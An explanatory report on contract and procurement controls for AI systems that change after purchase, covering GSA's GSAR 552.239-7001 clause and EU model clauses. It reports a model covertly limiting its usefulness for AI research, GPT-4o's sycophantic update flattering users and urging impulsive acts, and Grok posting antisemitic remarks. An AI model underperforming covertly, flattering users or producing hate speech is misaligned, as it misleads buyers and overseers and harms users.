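# Contractual and procurement controls over AI systems whose behaviour changes after deployment

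## What can change in an AI system after a buyer has accepted it?

An organisation that buys an AI system usually buys a service. The model runs on somebody else's computers, and the people who run it keep changing it throughout the contract. Government departments, hospitals, banks and law firms all buy such systems, many of them built on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. After the buyer has tested and accepted the system, the model, its instructions, the filters around it and the data it reads can all change, often without the buyer having any say. Buyers use contractual and procurement controls to try to limit such changes, or at least to hear of them. These controls include contract clauses, the vendor's published rules, and approvals that the buyer or a regulator must give before a change takes effect.

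### The parties and their contract

A developer trains the model and controls its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are developers. An integrator builds another company's model into a product and sells it. The buyer is the organisation that pays, and the users are its staff or the public it serves. The vendor is whoever holds the contract with the buyer, and may be the developer or an integrator. A buyer who deals with an integrator often has no contract with the company that can change the model. Sometimes there is also a cloud company between the developer and the buyer, which rents out the developer's model on its own machines.

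Suppose a city buys an assistant to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. Its specification sets out which questions the assistant must handle and how many wrong answers the city will accept. Markham (2026), in *Procuring Trust*, a guide for British public bodies from the law firm Gowling WLG, warns that buyers cannot tell from the label "AI-powered" what they are getting. She advises them to write a one-page brief covering what the tool is for, what it will influence and what counts as success, with an acceptable error level where that makes sense.

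The acceptance test is the check the city runs before it takes delivery. A warranty is the vendor's promise about the product's qualities, for instance that it will match the specification for a year. A service level is a measurable promise about the running service, most often the share of time it is available. If the service falls short, the vendor typically owes a credit on the bill. Termination clauses state when either side may end the contract and what help the vendor must give the buyer as it ends.

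Several documents usually apply at once, including the signed contract and the vendor's usage policy (also called an acceptable use policy), which sets out what customers may do with the model. An order of precedence determines which document takes priority when two conflict. A flow-down clause obliges the main contractor to impose a term on its subcontractors. Without one, the city may have a right to advance notice of changes from its integrator, while the integrator has no such right against the developer and learns of a new model only when the public does.

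Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, divide a public purchase into six stages: needs assessment, tender specification, supplier evaluation, contracting, acceptance testing and operational monitoring. They want tenders to address change explicitly, through limits on autonomous learning, notice to users when behaviour shifts, approval of model updates, and guarantees of stable behaviour for critical functions. Their scheme is conceptual and they have not yet tried it on real purchases, but it correctly identifies the difficulty, which is that most of the change happens after the system goes into use, when five of the six stages are over.

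### The layers of a running system

When a resident types a question, the product first adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the resident does not normally see. It may search a store of documents and add the relevant passages (retrieval), and it may let the model use tools such as a benefits calculator. Technical safeguards, including refusals, filters and classifiers, enforce limits on the text going in and out. Routing software picks a server and sometimes a different model. The model then runs on particular chips at a particular precision, the number of digits the hardware keeps in each calculation.

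A change at any of these steps can change the answer, and most of the steps lie outside the model. The model itself can change while its name stays the same, because many names are aliases that the developer can point to a newer version without the customer changing anything. Some developers also offer snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions that a customer can request by name until the developer retires them.

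| Layer | Example of a change | Who controls it | Would the buyer normally see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer trains the model further and puts the result into service | Developer, or the buyer if it runs its own copy | Only if the developer announces it |
| Version behind an alias | The developer points the name to a newer model | Developer | Sometimes, from release notes; the name stays the same |
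| System prompt and default settings | One added line limits the length of answers | Whoever builds the product: developer, integrator or buyer | Rarely, unless the buyer wrote the prompt or the builder publishes it |
| Safeguards | The developer adjusts a classifier, which then blocks more questions or fewer | Mostly the developer; an integrator may add its own | New refusals, yes; a loosened filter, hardly ever |
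| Retrieval data | Someone replaces a guidance document, or a web page changes | Buyer or integrator for stored documents, outsiders for the web | Yes for its own documents, seldom for the rest |
| Tools | An outside search service starts to return different results | The tool's owner; the integrator or buyer chooses which tools to connect | When the tool breaks, less often when its results shift |
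| Fine-tuning or continued learning | Someone trains the model on recent cases from the buyer's own files | Whoever runs the training | Yes if the buyer ordered it, otherwise only through notice |
| Request routing | A question goes to another server or a weaker model | Developer, cloud company or integrator | Only if the product labels each answer with the model that gave it |
| Serving hardware and precision | The model moves to other chips, which round numbers differently | Developer or cloud company | Almost never |
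| Users' inputs | Residents begin to ask about a new benefit | Users, and to some extent the buyer | Only if the buyer keeps and reads its logs |

A system can get worse without anyone changing it, as in the last row, where the same assistant receives different questions. Drift, a change in performance over time, includes this case too.

Developers' own fault reports give the best view of the layers that buyers rarely see. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a fall in the quality of the company's Claude models in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure faults. One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour on 31 August. The routing was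 "sticky", so a customer sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. Misrouting also varied by sales channel, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

A repair exposed another of the three faults. Some operations on Google's chips ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, and they could produce different results for the most probable next word. When engineers rewrote the code to fix this, they removed an older workaround that had been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic thought its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

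Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces problems with the company's coding tool to three changes made in March and April 2026 to the product around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the tool discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt to shorten answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but when engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. None of the three changes affected customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API), so two buyers whose contracts named the same model that April could have had systems that behaved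 differently.

A supplier's safeguards can change what a buyer gets even when nothing has malfunctioned. In June 2026, Anthropic released a top-tier model, Claude Fable 5, with a policy of covertly limiting its usefulness for some AI research. Anthropic had described the policy in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, but a buyer in that field who skipped the card would have had no way to distinguish a deliberate limit from a weak answer. Fortune (2026) reported that the company dropped the covert part after a backlash that began within hours of the release. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's promise that such requests would now "visibly fall back" to an older model, Opus 4.8.

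Even when model switching is visible, the system can keep changing after a buyer accepts it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers check every request to Fable 5, along with the files, search results and connected data it reads, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. In Anthropic's own apps, a notice then names the model that answered. API customers get a stopped response unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic updated its biology classifier on its own platforms on 6 August 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow, so for a while the filter applied to a question could depend on where the customer had bought the model.

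This also makes testing harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that even professional testers could not easily tell whether the top-tier model or a lesser one was answering under the Fable 5 name. Some of them withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had begun to retain prompts for 30 days. A buyer with a confidential acceptance test must likewise decide whether to run it on a system whose supplier retains prompts.

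A buyer can also lose access to the system. After the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off all users because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. Customers regained access on 1 July.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added its model GPT-4o to the chatbot ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this unintended change got through the company's checks.

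OpenAI makes such an update by training the model further. Staff test many small adjustments separately and then combine them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting behaviour depends on which signals the developer uses and how heavily it weights each one. This time OpenAI combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

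The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off, though their worry was more about tone and style. OpenAI weighed that impression against the good test results, launched the update, and later called the decision wrong.

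OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The update ran for about four days before the withdrawal started. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used the product each week. Within a week, those users had the old model, the new model, the new model with altered instructions, and then the old model again, all under the same name.

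OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle", and it admitted that its release notes had too little detail. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Those promises concern its own process, and a customer would need a contract term to enforce them. Many contracts impose duties when there is a material change, meaning one large enough to meet the contract's definition. If the definition had left that judgment to the developer, this update would probably not have qualified. Re-running the developer's own evaluations would not have helped a buyer either, since the model had passed them.

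### Grok's instructions in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts that mention it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began to post antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes in reply to posts that did nothing to invite them, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed code in an update it had made upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update gave the bot a set of old instructions that the company no longer meant to use.

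xAI's engineers ran experiments on the individual lines and picked out three as the cause. One told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In xAI's analysis these lines led the bot to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values in some circumstances, and to reinforce whatever a thread already contained, hate speech included. xAI (2025) put the shutdown at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, about 16 hours after the change. The company added that the underlying language model had played no part and that its other Grok services had run as normal.

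The company also said that it usually evaluates a new model alone, then connects it to the bot and tests the combination, including the system prompt, against the range of personas found on X. It did not say whether the upstream code had gone through the same checks. Tests of the model and of the prompt as written could not have caught the fault, because other software added the harmful text afterwards.

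xAI's explanation omits a deliberate change from a few days earlier. Over the 4 July weekend, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported, the company had edited Grok's public instructions so that it would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Decoder, summarising tests by the New York Times, reported that by 11 July xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, though it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. Simple edits to the prompt accounted for most of the changes. How much of the output on 8 July came from the deliberate edit and how much from the accident is hard to settle from outside. In either case a few sentences of instruction were enough to change the bot's behaviour in days or hours.

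On 14 July, six days after xAI switched the bot off, the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out tasks over many steps. The department was not buying the bot on X, and if xAI's account is right, the July fault would not have reached a separate government service. But such a service has its own instructions and connecting code, and the department would learn nothing about a later edit to either from testing the Grok model.

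### Where ordinary software terms fit badly

The law firm Wiggin (2025) points out that AI systems may return different results from identical inputs and typically keep changing after deployment. Standard software contracts are written for a product that gives the same output for the same input and changes only when somebody installs a new version.

A simple acceptance test is unreliable when an AI system's output varies. Suppose the city asks its assistant 20 questions and requires 20 correct answers. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the assistant's chance of passing is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. An assistant that is right only 90% of the time still has about a 12% chance of passing, so the result is weak evidence of which assistant the city has. Wiggin recommends replacing one-off pass/fail tests with thresholds, such as a minimum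 accuracy over a large sample. The city would then need a statistical test to decide whether a later drop in measured accuracy reflects a real decline or chance variation.

Service levels have a different weakness because they mostly measure whether the system responds. A promise of 99.9% availability permits about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. In the hour when 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, those servers were still responding, so the fault would not have counted towards that limit. Anthropic logged the episode on its public status page as *Model output quality* (2025), but a customer whose contract gives credits only for downtime would get none for it. Vendors are wary of promising more. Wiggin notes that service levels for AI often cover process, such as data quality and timely investigation, but don't guarantee outcomes. The contract for a benefits assistant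 may then entitle the buyer to a prompt investigation of wrong answers without guaranteeing correct ones.

Acceptance is evidence of how one combination of weights, prompt, safeguards, documents and hardware performed on the days of the test. A warranty can also cover the system as it runs next year, but it helps only if the specification mentions the quality that later fails. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery in April 2025, and probably few of its customers had written a limit on flattery into their contracts.

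Blame is also hard to assign. If the city's assistant starts giving wrong answers in its ninth month, the cause could be the developer's update, the integrator's prompt, the city's own outdated documents or a new kind of question from residents. Markham advises matching liability to practical control, so that the customer bears the risk for the data and fine-tuning it controls and the supplier for model design and updates. This is sensible, but it works only if somebody can tell which layer changed. In 2025 Anthropic needed weeks to separate three overlapping faults, even with full access to its own servers. A city that buys through an integrator would start with very little evidence beyond the wrong answers.

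## What does the US government's contract clause require when a model changes?

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing programmes for the whole US federal government. Since 19 October 2026 it has had a standard contract clause for large language models (LLMs), GSAR 552.239-7001, which addresses models that change after purchase. The clause should give an agency time to test a replacement model, notice of changes that make the system worse, and the right to run its own tests on the live system. How useful these terms are depends largely on whether the contractor controls the model or resells someone else's.

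The policy behind the clause dates from April 2025, when the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. Under the memo, agencies are to address testing, monitoring and updates in their contracts and make it easy for vendors to offer "state-of-the-art AI capabilities". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) later quoted that phrase against GSA in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, on behalf of firms that sell to the government. The two aims can conflict, because an agency has to accept frequent changes to get the newest models but slow them down to keep a system behaving as tested. The memo binds only agencies, so a contractor has no obligations under it until a contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, puts a term into the contract.

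### From draft to class deviation

In March 2026, GSA issued a draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of long-term contracts with terms agreed in advance. It then delayed the rollout and took comments until 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA announced a revised draft on 17 June in a Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and invited comments until 3 August. It published the final text at the end of September in a memo, RGO-2026-01.

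That memo approves class deviations, which are permissions to depart from a procurement regulation for a whole category of contracts. The regulation here is GSA's own acquisition regulation (the GSAR). Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, approved a first set in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, and GSA later added the AI clause. The agency can use a deviation immediately, before the public rulemaking that a permanent change needs. The FedScoop reporter Will (2026) explained in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause works as policy until GSA either withdraws it or writes it into the regulation after another round of comment. The wording may therefore change again while contracts with the present version are still running.

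The clause doesn't automatically apply to older contracts. In an April version of the memo, GSA (2026) applied such changes to new solicitations and contracts from their effective date and let contracting officers decide whether to add them to existing contracts. An agency that bought an assistant in 2025 may have none of these rights unless its contracting officer has since negotiated them.

The clause's scope has also changed between versions. The March draft applied to any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". In June GSA limited it to contracts in which an LLM processes government data, meaning what the government puts into the model and what comes out. It exempted models built into common commercial products, such as word processors, and models incidental to the purchase. The final version applies where an LLM is a material feature of what the government is buying and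 handles government data. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), that includes chatbots, agents, and document and productivity tools that contain an LLM. A contractor's purely internal use of AI generally falls outside the clause. Covering office tools makes sense because an assistant in a word processor can change just as a stand-alone chatbot can, and its users are probably less likely to notice.

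| Subject | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses | LLMs that are a material feature and handle government data, including office tools |
| Access to a successor model | Reasonable effort to give 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor) | The same periods and qualifier | The same, with a weaker duty where a third party controls the retirement |
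| Notice of a harmful change | Within seven days of identifying it | Within seven days of identifying it | Within seven days of identifying it, if the change itself is also "material" |
| The government's own benchmarks | Allowed at any time; contractor must supply the tools | Allowed; the government may keep them secret | Allowed; contractor makes best efforts to supply the tools |
| The contractor's suppliers | Contractor answers for their adherence | Contractor passes terms down to four kinds of supplier, or obtains their attestations | Contractor passes terms down to subcontractors that handle government data, and makes best efforts to vet them |
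| Conflict with the vendor's terms | Clause wins | Clause wins | Clause wins, including over click-through terms |

### Access to the successor model

Before a contractor withdraws or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor while the old model still runs. This evaluation window lasts at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, and the contractor must also supply the successor's documentation. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Law Zava, 2026), a blog post on the final clause, places the duty in paragraph (i) and recommends the structure to private buyers.

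GSA's June wording keeps these periods and the words "reasonable effort" from the March draft, although the law firm PilieroMazza called it "far less burdensome than the prior version". Under that standard, a contractor that makes a sensible attempt and fails has still kept its promise, so Law Zava warns against treating the window as a guarantee. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5 for all users because of the government's export controls. No contractor could have kept the model running beside a successor for 30 days, and under this wording none would have been in breach.

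Deciding what counts as a version is harder. The March draft did not define "major" or "minor", and developers number their models as they like. OpenAI released five significant updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under one name. An agency could have asked for 75 days of testing that year if each update was a minor version, or 150 days if each was a major one. If OpenAI regarded them as adjustments to an existing model, the agency might have had no testing period. On a plain reading, a developer that points an alias to a new model is "replacing" the old one, but an agency would do better to say so in its order to avoid a later dispute.

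The March draft allowed that sort of bargaining. Its last paragraph let the agency and the contractor agree to revise the change terms when they placed an individual order. They could strengthen the window or give it up in return for a lower price. The benchmark right was not on the list of terms they could revise.

### An illustrative retirement

The following timeline is illustrative, though it borrows its dates from a real retirement. According to Law Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire the snapshot claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 on 30 November, and recommended claude-sonnet-5-5 in its place. The old snapshot's name carries the date 29 September 2025, so it would have lasted about 14 months. Suppose that a federal agency uses it through an integrator, that their contract contains GSA's clause, and that the integrator receives the notice on the day Anthropic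 sends it. (The real notice went out 19 days before the clause took effect.)

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Days until retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 30 September | The developer announces the retirement | 61 |
| Wednesday 7 October | The integrator's five business days for telling the agency run out | 54 |
| Saturday 31 October | Last day on which a full 30-day window can open | 30 |
| Sunday 15 November | Last day on which a full 15-day window can open | 15 |
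| Monday 30 November | The old model stops answering | 0 |

An agency that hears on 7 October has 24 days to prepare its test cases before the latest start of a 30-day window. Excluding weekends, Veterans Day and Thanksgiving, the 30 days from 31 October contain 18 working days, and the 15 days from 15 November contain nine. In that time staff have to run the successor on the agency's own cases, judge the answers, rewrite any prompts that no longer work, and test again. Law Zava notes that OpenAI had also scheduled its Evals dashboard and programming interface to shut down on 30 November, so an agency that had built its tests there would have had to move them in the same weeks.

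However, the agency cannot insist on 31 October, because the final clause has an exception for retirements that a third party controls. The integrator must pass on the developer's notice within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. If the integrator needs until 20 November to connect the new model to its product, the agency gets ten days of overlap and may have no claim as long as the integrator really tried. "Best efforts" sounds stricter than the "reasonable efforts" of the main rule, but American courts have not consistently distinguished the two phrases.

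The five days also start only when the integrator hears of the retirement. If it rents the model from a cloud company that takes a week to forward the developer's notice, the deadline for telling the agency falls about a week later, but the retirement date does not change. The duty to provide access to a successor does not require anyone to keep the old model running, so an agency that finds the successor unfit on 25 November has five days to find an alternative.

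Even so, the exception is probably realistic. An integrator cannot keep a model running on a developer's servers, and if GSA had insisted on 30 days in every case, integrators might have raised their prices to cover the risk or stopped bidding. An agency can protect itself better by asking, before it signs, how much retirement notice the developer has promised the integrator. It also needs a set of tests ready before any notice arrives because, as Law Zava points out, an evaluation window is of little use without one.

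### Notice of harmful changes

The second duty covers changes that make a system worse, even if the model's name stays the same. The contractor must notify the agency within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that materially increases bias in the outputs, decreases safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and the negative effects the contractor found. The description of the evaluation may be the most useful part to an agency, because it shows whether anybody tested the change properly.

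The seven-day notice period starts at identification, so the agency gets no advance warning. For OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, a notice under GSA's clause would have been due about five days after the old version was restored. The duty is even weaker when nobody identifies the fault. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 continued for weeks before its engineers understood it, and the notice period would probably not have started during that time. The clause also creates the wrong incentive, because a contractor that tests little will find little to report.

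GSA has also narrowed the trigger. In March it covered "any AI service change" with a materially harmful effect, and in June "any change". The final clause, as Will quotes it, covers a "material change that materially increases" bias or has one of the other effects. The change itself must now be material, however harmful its effect. xAI traced Grok's failure of July 2025 to three lines of instruction, which a contractor could call a trivial change even though the effect was severe. The better reading is that a change with serious effects is material for that reason, but then the first "material" adds nothing, and lawyers tend to assume that every word in a contract has a purpose.

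A contractor has to report weaker guardrails, but has to report stronger ones only if they degrade performance. A stricter biology filter could seriously disrupt the work of an agency whose analysts study disease outbreaks. To show that the contractor had to report it, the agency would have to argue that refusing legitimate questions degrades performance. That argument seems right, but the clause would be clearer if it explicitly listed new refusals.

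The June draft went further on advance notice. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, report that it required contractors to give 30 days' written notice before any planned material change, including a new or materially changed model, a new supplier, or a modification made to comply with foreign law. For emergency changes, the contractor had to notify the agency immediately and then describe what remedies or rollback were available, but the draft did not require it to carry out a rollback. Neither Will's nor Law Zava's account of the final clause mentions the 30-day notice or the emergency notice, so an agency that wants them should check its own contract and, if they are missing, add them to the order.

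### Tests on the live system

Because notice depends on what the contractor finds, the agency's own tests matter more. According to Will, the final clause lets the government run its own automated tests of the model at its discretion. These tests can cover bias, false answers, safety problems and unsolicited ideological content, and the government can add other criteria. The ideology criterion comes from a July 2025 executive order against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

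The right to test covers the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users. This is sensible because an agency that tests only the bare model can miss problems in the product around it. Anthropic's coding tool got worse in spring 2026 because of such a problem, and customers who called the same models directly were not affected. Law Zava suggests trying the testing route during a pilot, since an agency can learn little from a demonstration on a separate connection about the service its staff will use. The final clause also requires contractors to make available a summary of routing decisions, where the system makes and records them, so that an agency can check which model answered its test questions.

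Under GSA's March draft, the government owned the benchmarks, test data and methods and had no duty to disclose them. Letson and colleagues report that the government could still keep them secret under the June draft. Secrecy is useful because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. The drafts also prohibited contractors from using government data to improve their models, and limited human review of that data. These terms partly address the worry that led some testers to withhold their private questions from Fable 5, though the agency still has to trust the vendor to obey them.

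The secrecy is harder on contractors, because a contractor told that its model failed a secret test cannot easily tell whether the model or the test is at fault. GSA's June draft partly addressed this by requiring the government to disclose enough for the contractor to understand and remedy an adverse finding.

GSA also weakened the contractor's testing obligation between the March version and the final text. In March the contractor had to provide tools and interfaces for automated testing of the production system, but now it only has to make best efforts to do so. The change will probably make little difference if the contractor is a developer that already sells access through a programming interface. But if it is an integrator whose assistant exists only as a chat window inside another product, the agency could have a right to test and no practical way to submit 500 questions.

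An agency may also find that a model's performance has declined but have trouble proving a breach. The June draft required the model to be truthful, and the Coalition objected that no current LLM can guarantee this. GSA agreed to a softer standard, under which the contractor must use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model so that its factual answers prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. If an update raises the rate of wrong answers from 4% to 8%, the contractor may have to give notice but still have met that standard. The government can suspend use of the model at any time, but the agency would want its own accuracy threshold in the order to support a claim for poor performance.

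### Precedence over the vendor's terms

A developer's standard terms often reserve the right to change or withdraw a model at any time. GSA therefore put its clause at the top of the contract's order of precedence. The June draft treated the clause as part of the "schedule of supplies/services", the highest-ranking part of a GSA commercial contract, so that it prevailed over the contractor's policies and commercial agreements. Wiley reports that the final version also explicitly prevails over click-wrap terms, which a user accepts by pressing a button, and browse-wrap terms, which supposedly bind anyone who uses a website. A federal employee who clicks "I agree" on a new version of a product therefore does not give up the agency's evaluation window.

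The precedence rule settles conflicts only between the agency and its contractor, so an integrator can owe the agency notices that it has no right to obtain from the developer. The Coalition made this its main objection and asked GSA to limit the rule to terms on the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. GSA kept the wider rule. A narrower rule would have helped integrators, but an agency would have lost the window and the notices whenever a vendor's standard terms contradicted them.

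GSA's March draft went further and tried to control the model's behaviour. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or its supplier's discretionary policies. GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the ban would not have covered refusals that the developer had trained into the model. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) concluded that it would restrict filters and other guardrails that act while the model is answering, beyond those that the law requires. Since a guardrail and a trained refusal can both block the same request, an agency would often have struggled to show which one was responsible.

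It is less certain whether the ban is still in the clause. The ban came with a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", and in June GSA narrowed that licence to the work defined in the contract. Letson and colleagues count the ban among the provisions that stayed largely the same in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, appear to treat it as removed. Will's account of the final clause covers many of its changes but does not mention such a ban. The same issue arises under the Pentagon's separate "any lawful use" policy. A contractor or agency that cares about it can check its own contract for the ban's wording.

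Without the ban, the precedence rule does little to prevent refusals. It can stop a contractor from relying on a usage policy that contradicts the clause, but a classifier will keep blocking the same requests until someone reconfigures it.

### Contractors who do not control the model

The strongest complaints in the August comments came from companies that sell products built on other people's models. The Coalition pointed out that such a contractor often learns of a model change only from the developer's release notes, if there are any. It wanted the 30-day and seven-day notices to cover only changes the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover. This was fair for the 30-day notice, since contractors can't give advance notice of a change they haven't heard of, but the Coalition overstated its case on the seven-day notice, because that period already began only when the contractor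 identified the change.

BSA, a software industry group, argued that companies delivering finished LLM services would probably be unable to comply with the clause, and wanted it to exempt them unless they built and ran custom systems for the government. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asks for a risk-based standard in place of the absolute wording on material changes. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the flow-down terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model. An integrator that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, however, decides when to replace it, so it has much less excuse for missing an evaluation window.

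Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted that principle. The June draft attached duties to four roles (developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider), while the final clause attaches them to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that hosts the model and processes an agency's questions should still be covered, but probably not if it only publishes weights that the integrator runs.

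GSA made other concessions too. Contractors would have had to report any known failure to follow the clause within 72 hours, however small, but now have to report only material violations. They must make "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors, and can show compliance through flow-down terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of their own checks. The third-party exception for retirements also at least partly addresses the Coalition's complaint. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that people who had commented on the drafts reacted in October with relief, but also with worries about how the clause would work in practice.

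The concessions make the clause easier to sign, but they don't strengthen the integrator's weak bargaining position. The Coalition told GSA that the major developers don't negotiate their standard terms or issue attestations for individual contracts. If that is right, many integrators will send a request, receive a refusal or a link to the developer's public documents, and file the exchange as proof of effort. The contractor would then be in full compliance, but the agency would get no more warning of a new model than any other customer.

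The Coalition proposed instead that GSA negotiate government terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those that had accepted, from which contractors could choose. This would suit contractors, who would no longer have to negotiate the terms themselves, but it would also give the task to the only buyer in the chain with enough purchasing power to get developers to promise notice of model changes. The final clause still leaves each contractor to ask for that promise itself.

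## How do other model clauses and commercial contracts handle change?

Buyers outside the US federal government often start from a template. The European Union and Australia both published AI clauses in March 2025 for public bodies to add to their contracts, and several groups offer shorter tools for cities, police forces and courts. The templates differ on which changes trigger a duty, whether the buyer learns of a change before or after it happens, and whether the buyer can refuse an update. The EU and Australian clauses do more to help the buyer get documents and explanations from a vendor than to provide advance warning of changes.

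### Substantial modification in the EU clauses

A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission released the updated EU clauses on 5 March 2025. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* lists a full version for high-risk AI, a light version that buyers can adapt for other systems, and a commentary on how to use them. The EU's AI Act treats high-risk systems as a serious danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. A program that decides who gets housing benefit would probably be high-risk, while an assistant that only answers residents' questions about the benefit probably would not. Both versions are voluntary. A buyer attaches the chosen version to a main contract, which must separately cover acceptance, liability and delivery dates.

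The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) defines the AI system to include any new versions. The supplier must keep the system in line with the technical requirements from delivery until the contract ends, so an update doesn't release the supplier from any of its obligations.

A "substantial modification" triggers extra duties. This is a change after delivery that affects the system's compliance with the clauses or alters the intended purpose for which the supplier assessed it. The definition excludes changes that the supplier foresaw or planned in its initial conformity assessment, which the supplier itself carries out before delivery.

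After a substantial modification, the supplier must update the technical documentation and the instructions for use and give them to the buyer. If the supplier made the modification, it must also repeat the conformity assessment. The buyer may order an audit, even if it has already held its one regular audit that year, and the supplier must make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer pays the auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs. A supplier that misses the deadline for fixing the defects is automatically in default.

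All of this comes after the change, and the clauses give the buyer no right to advance notice, no period for trying the new version alongside the old one, and no right to refuse it. The repeated assessment is also largely a paperwork check, in which the supplier verifies its quality management system, examines the technical documentation and confirms that the design process matches it. The documentation must include signed test reports, but the clauses firmly require tests of the system only before delivery.

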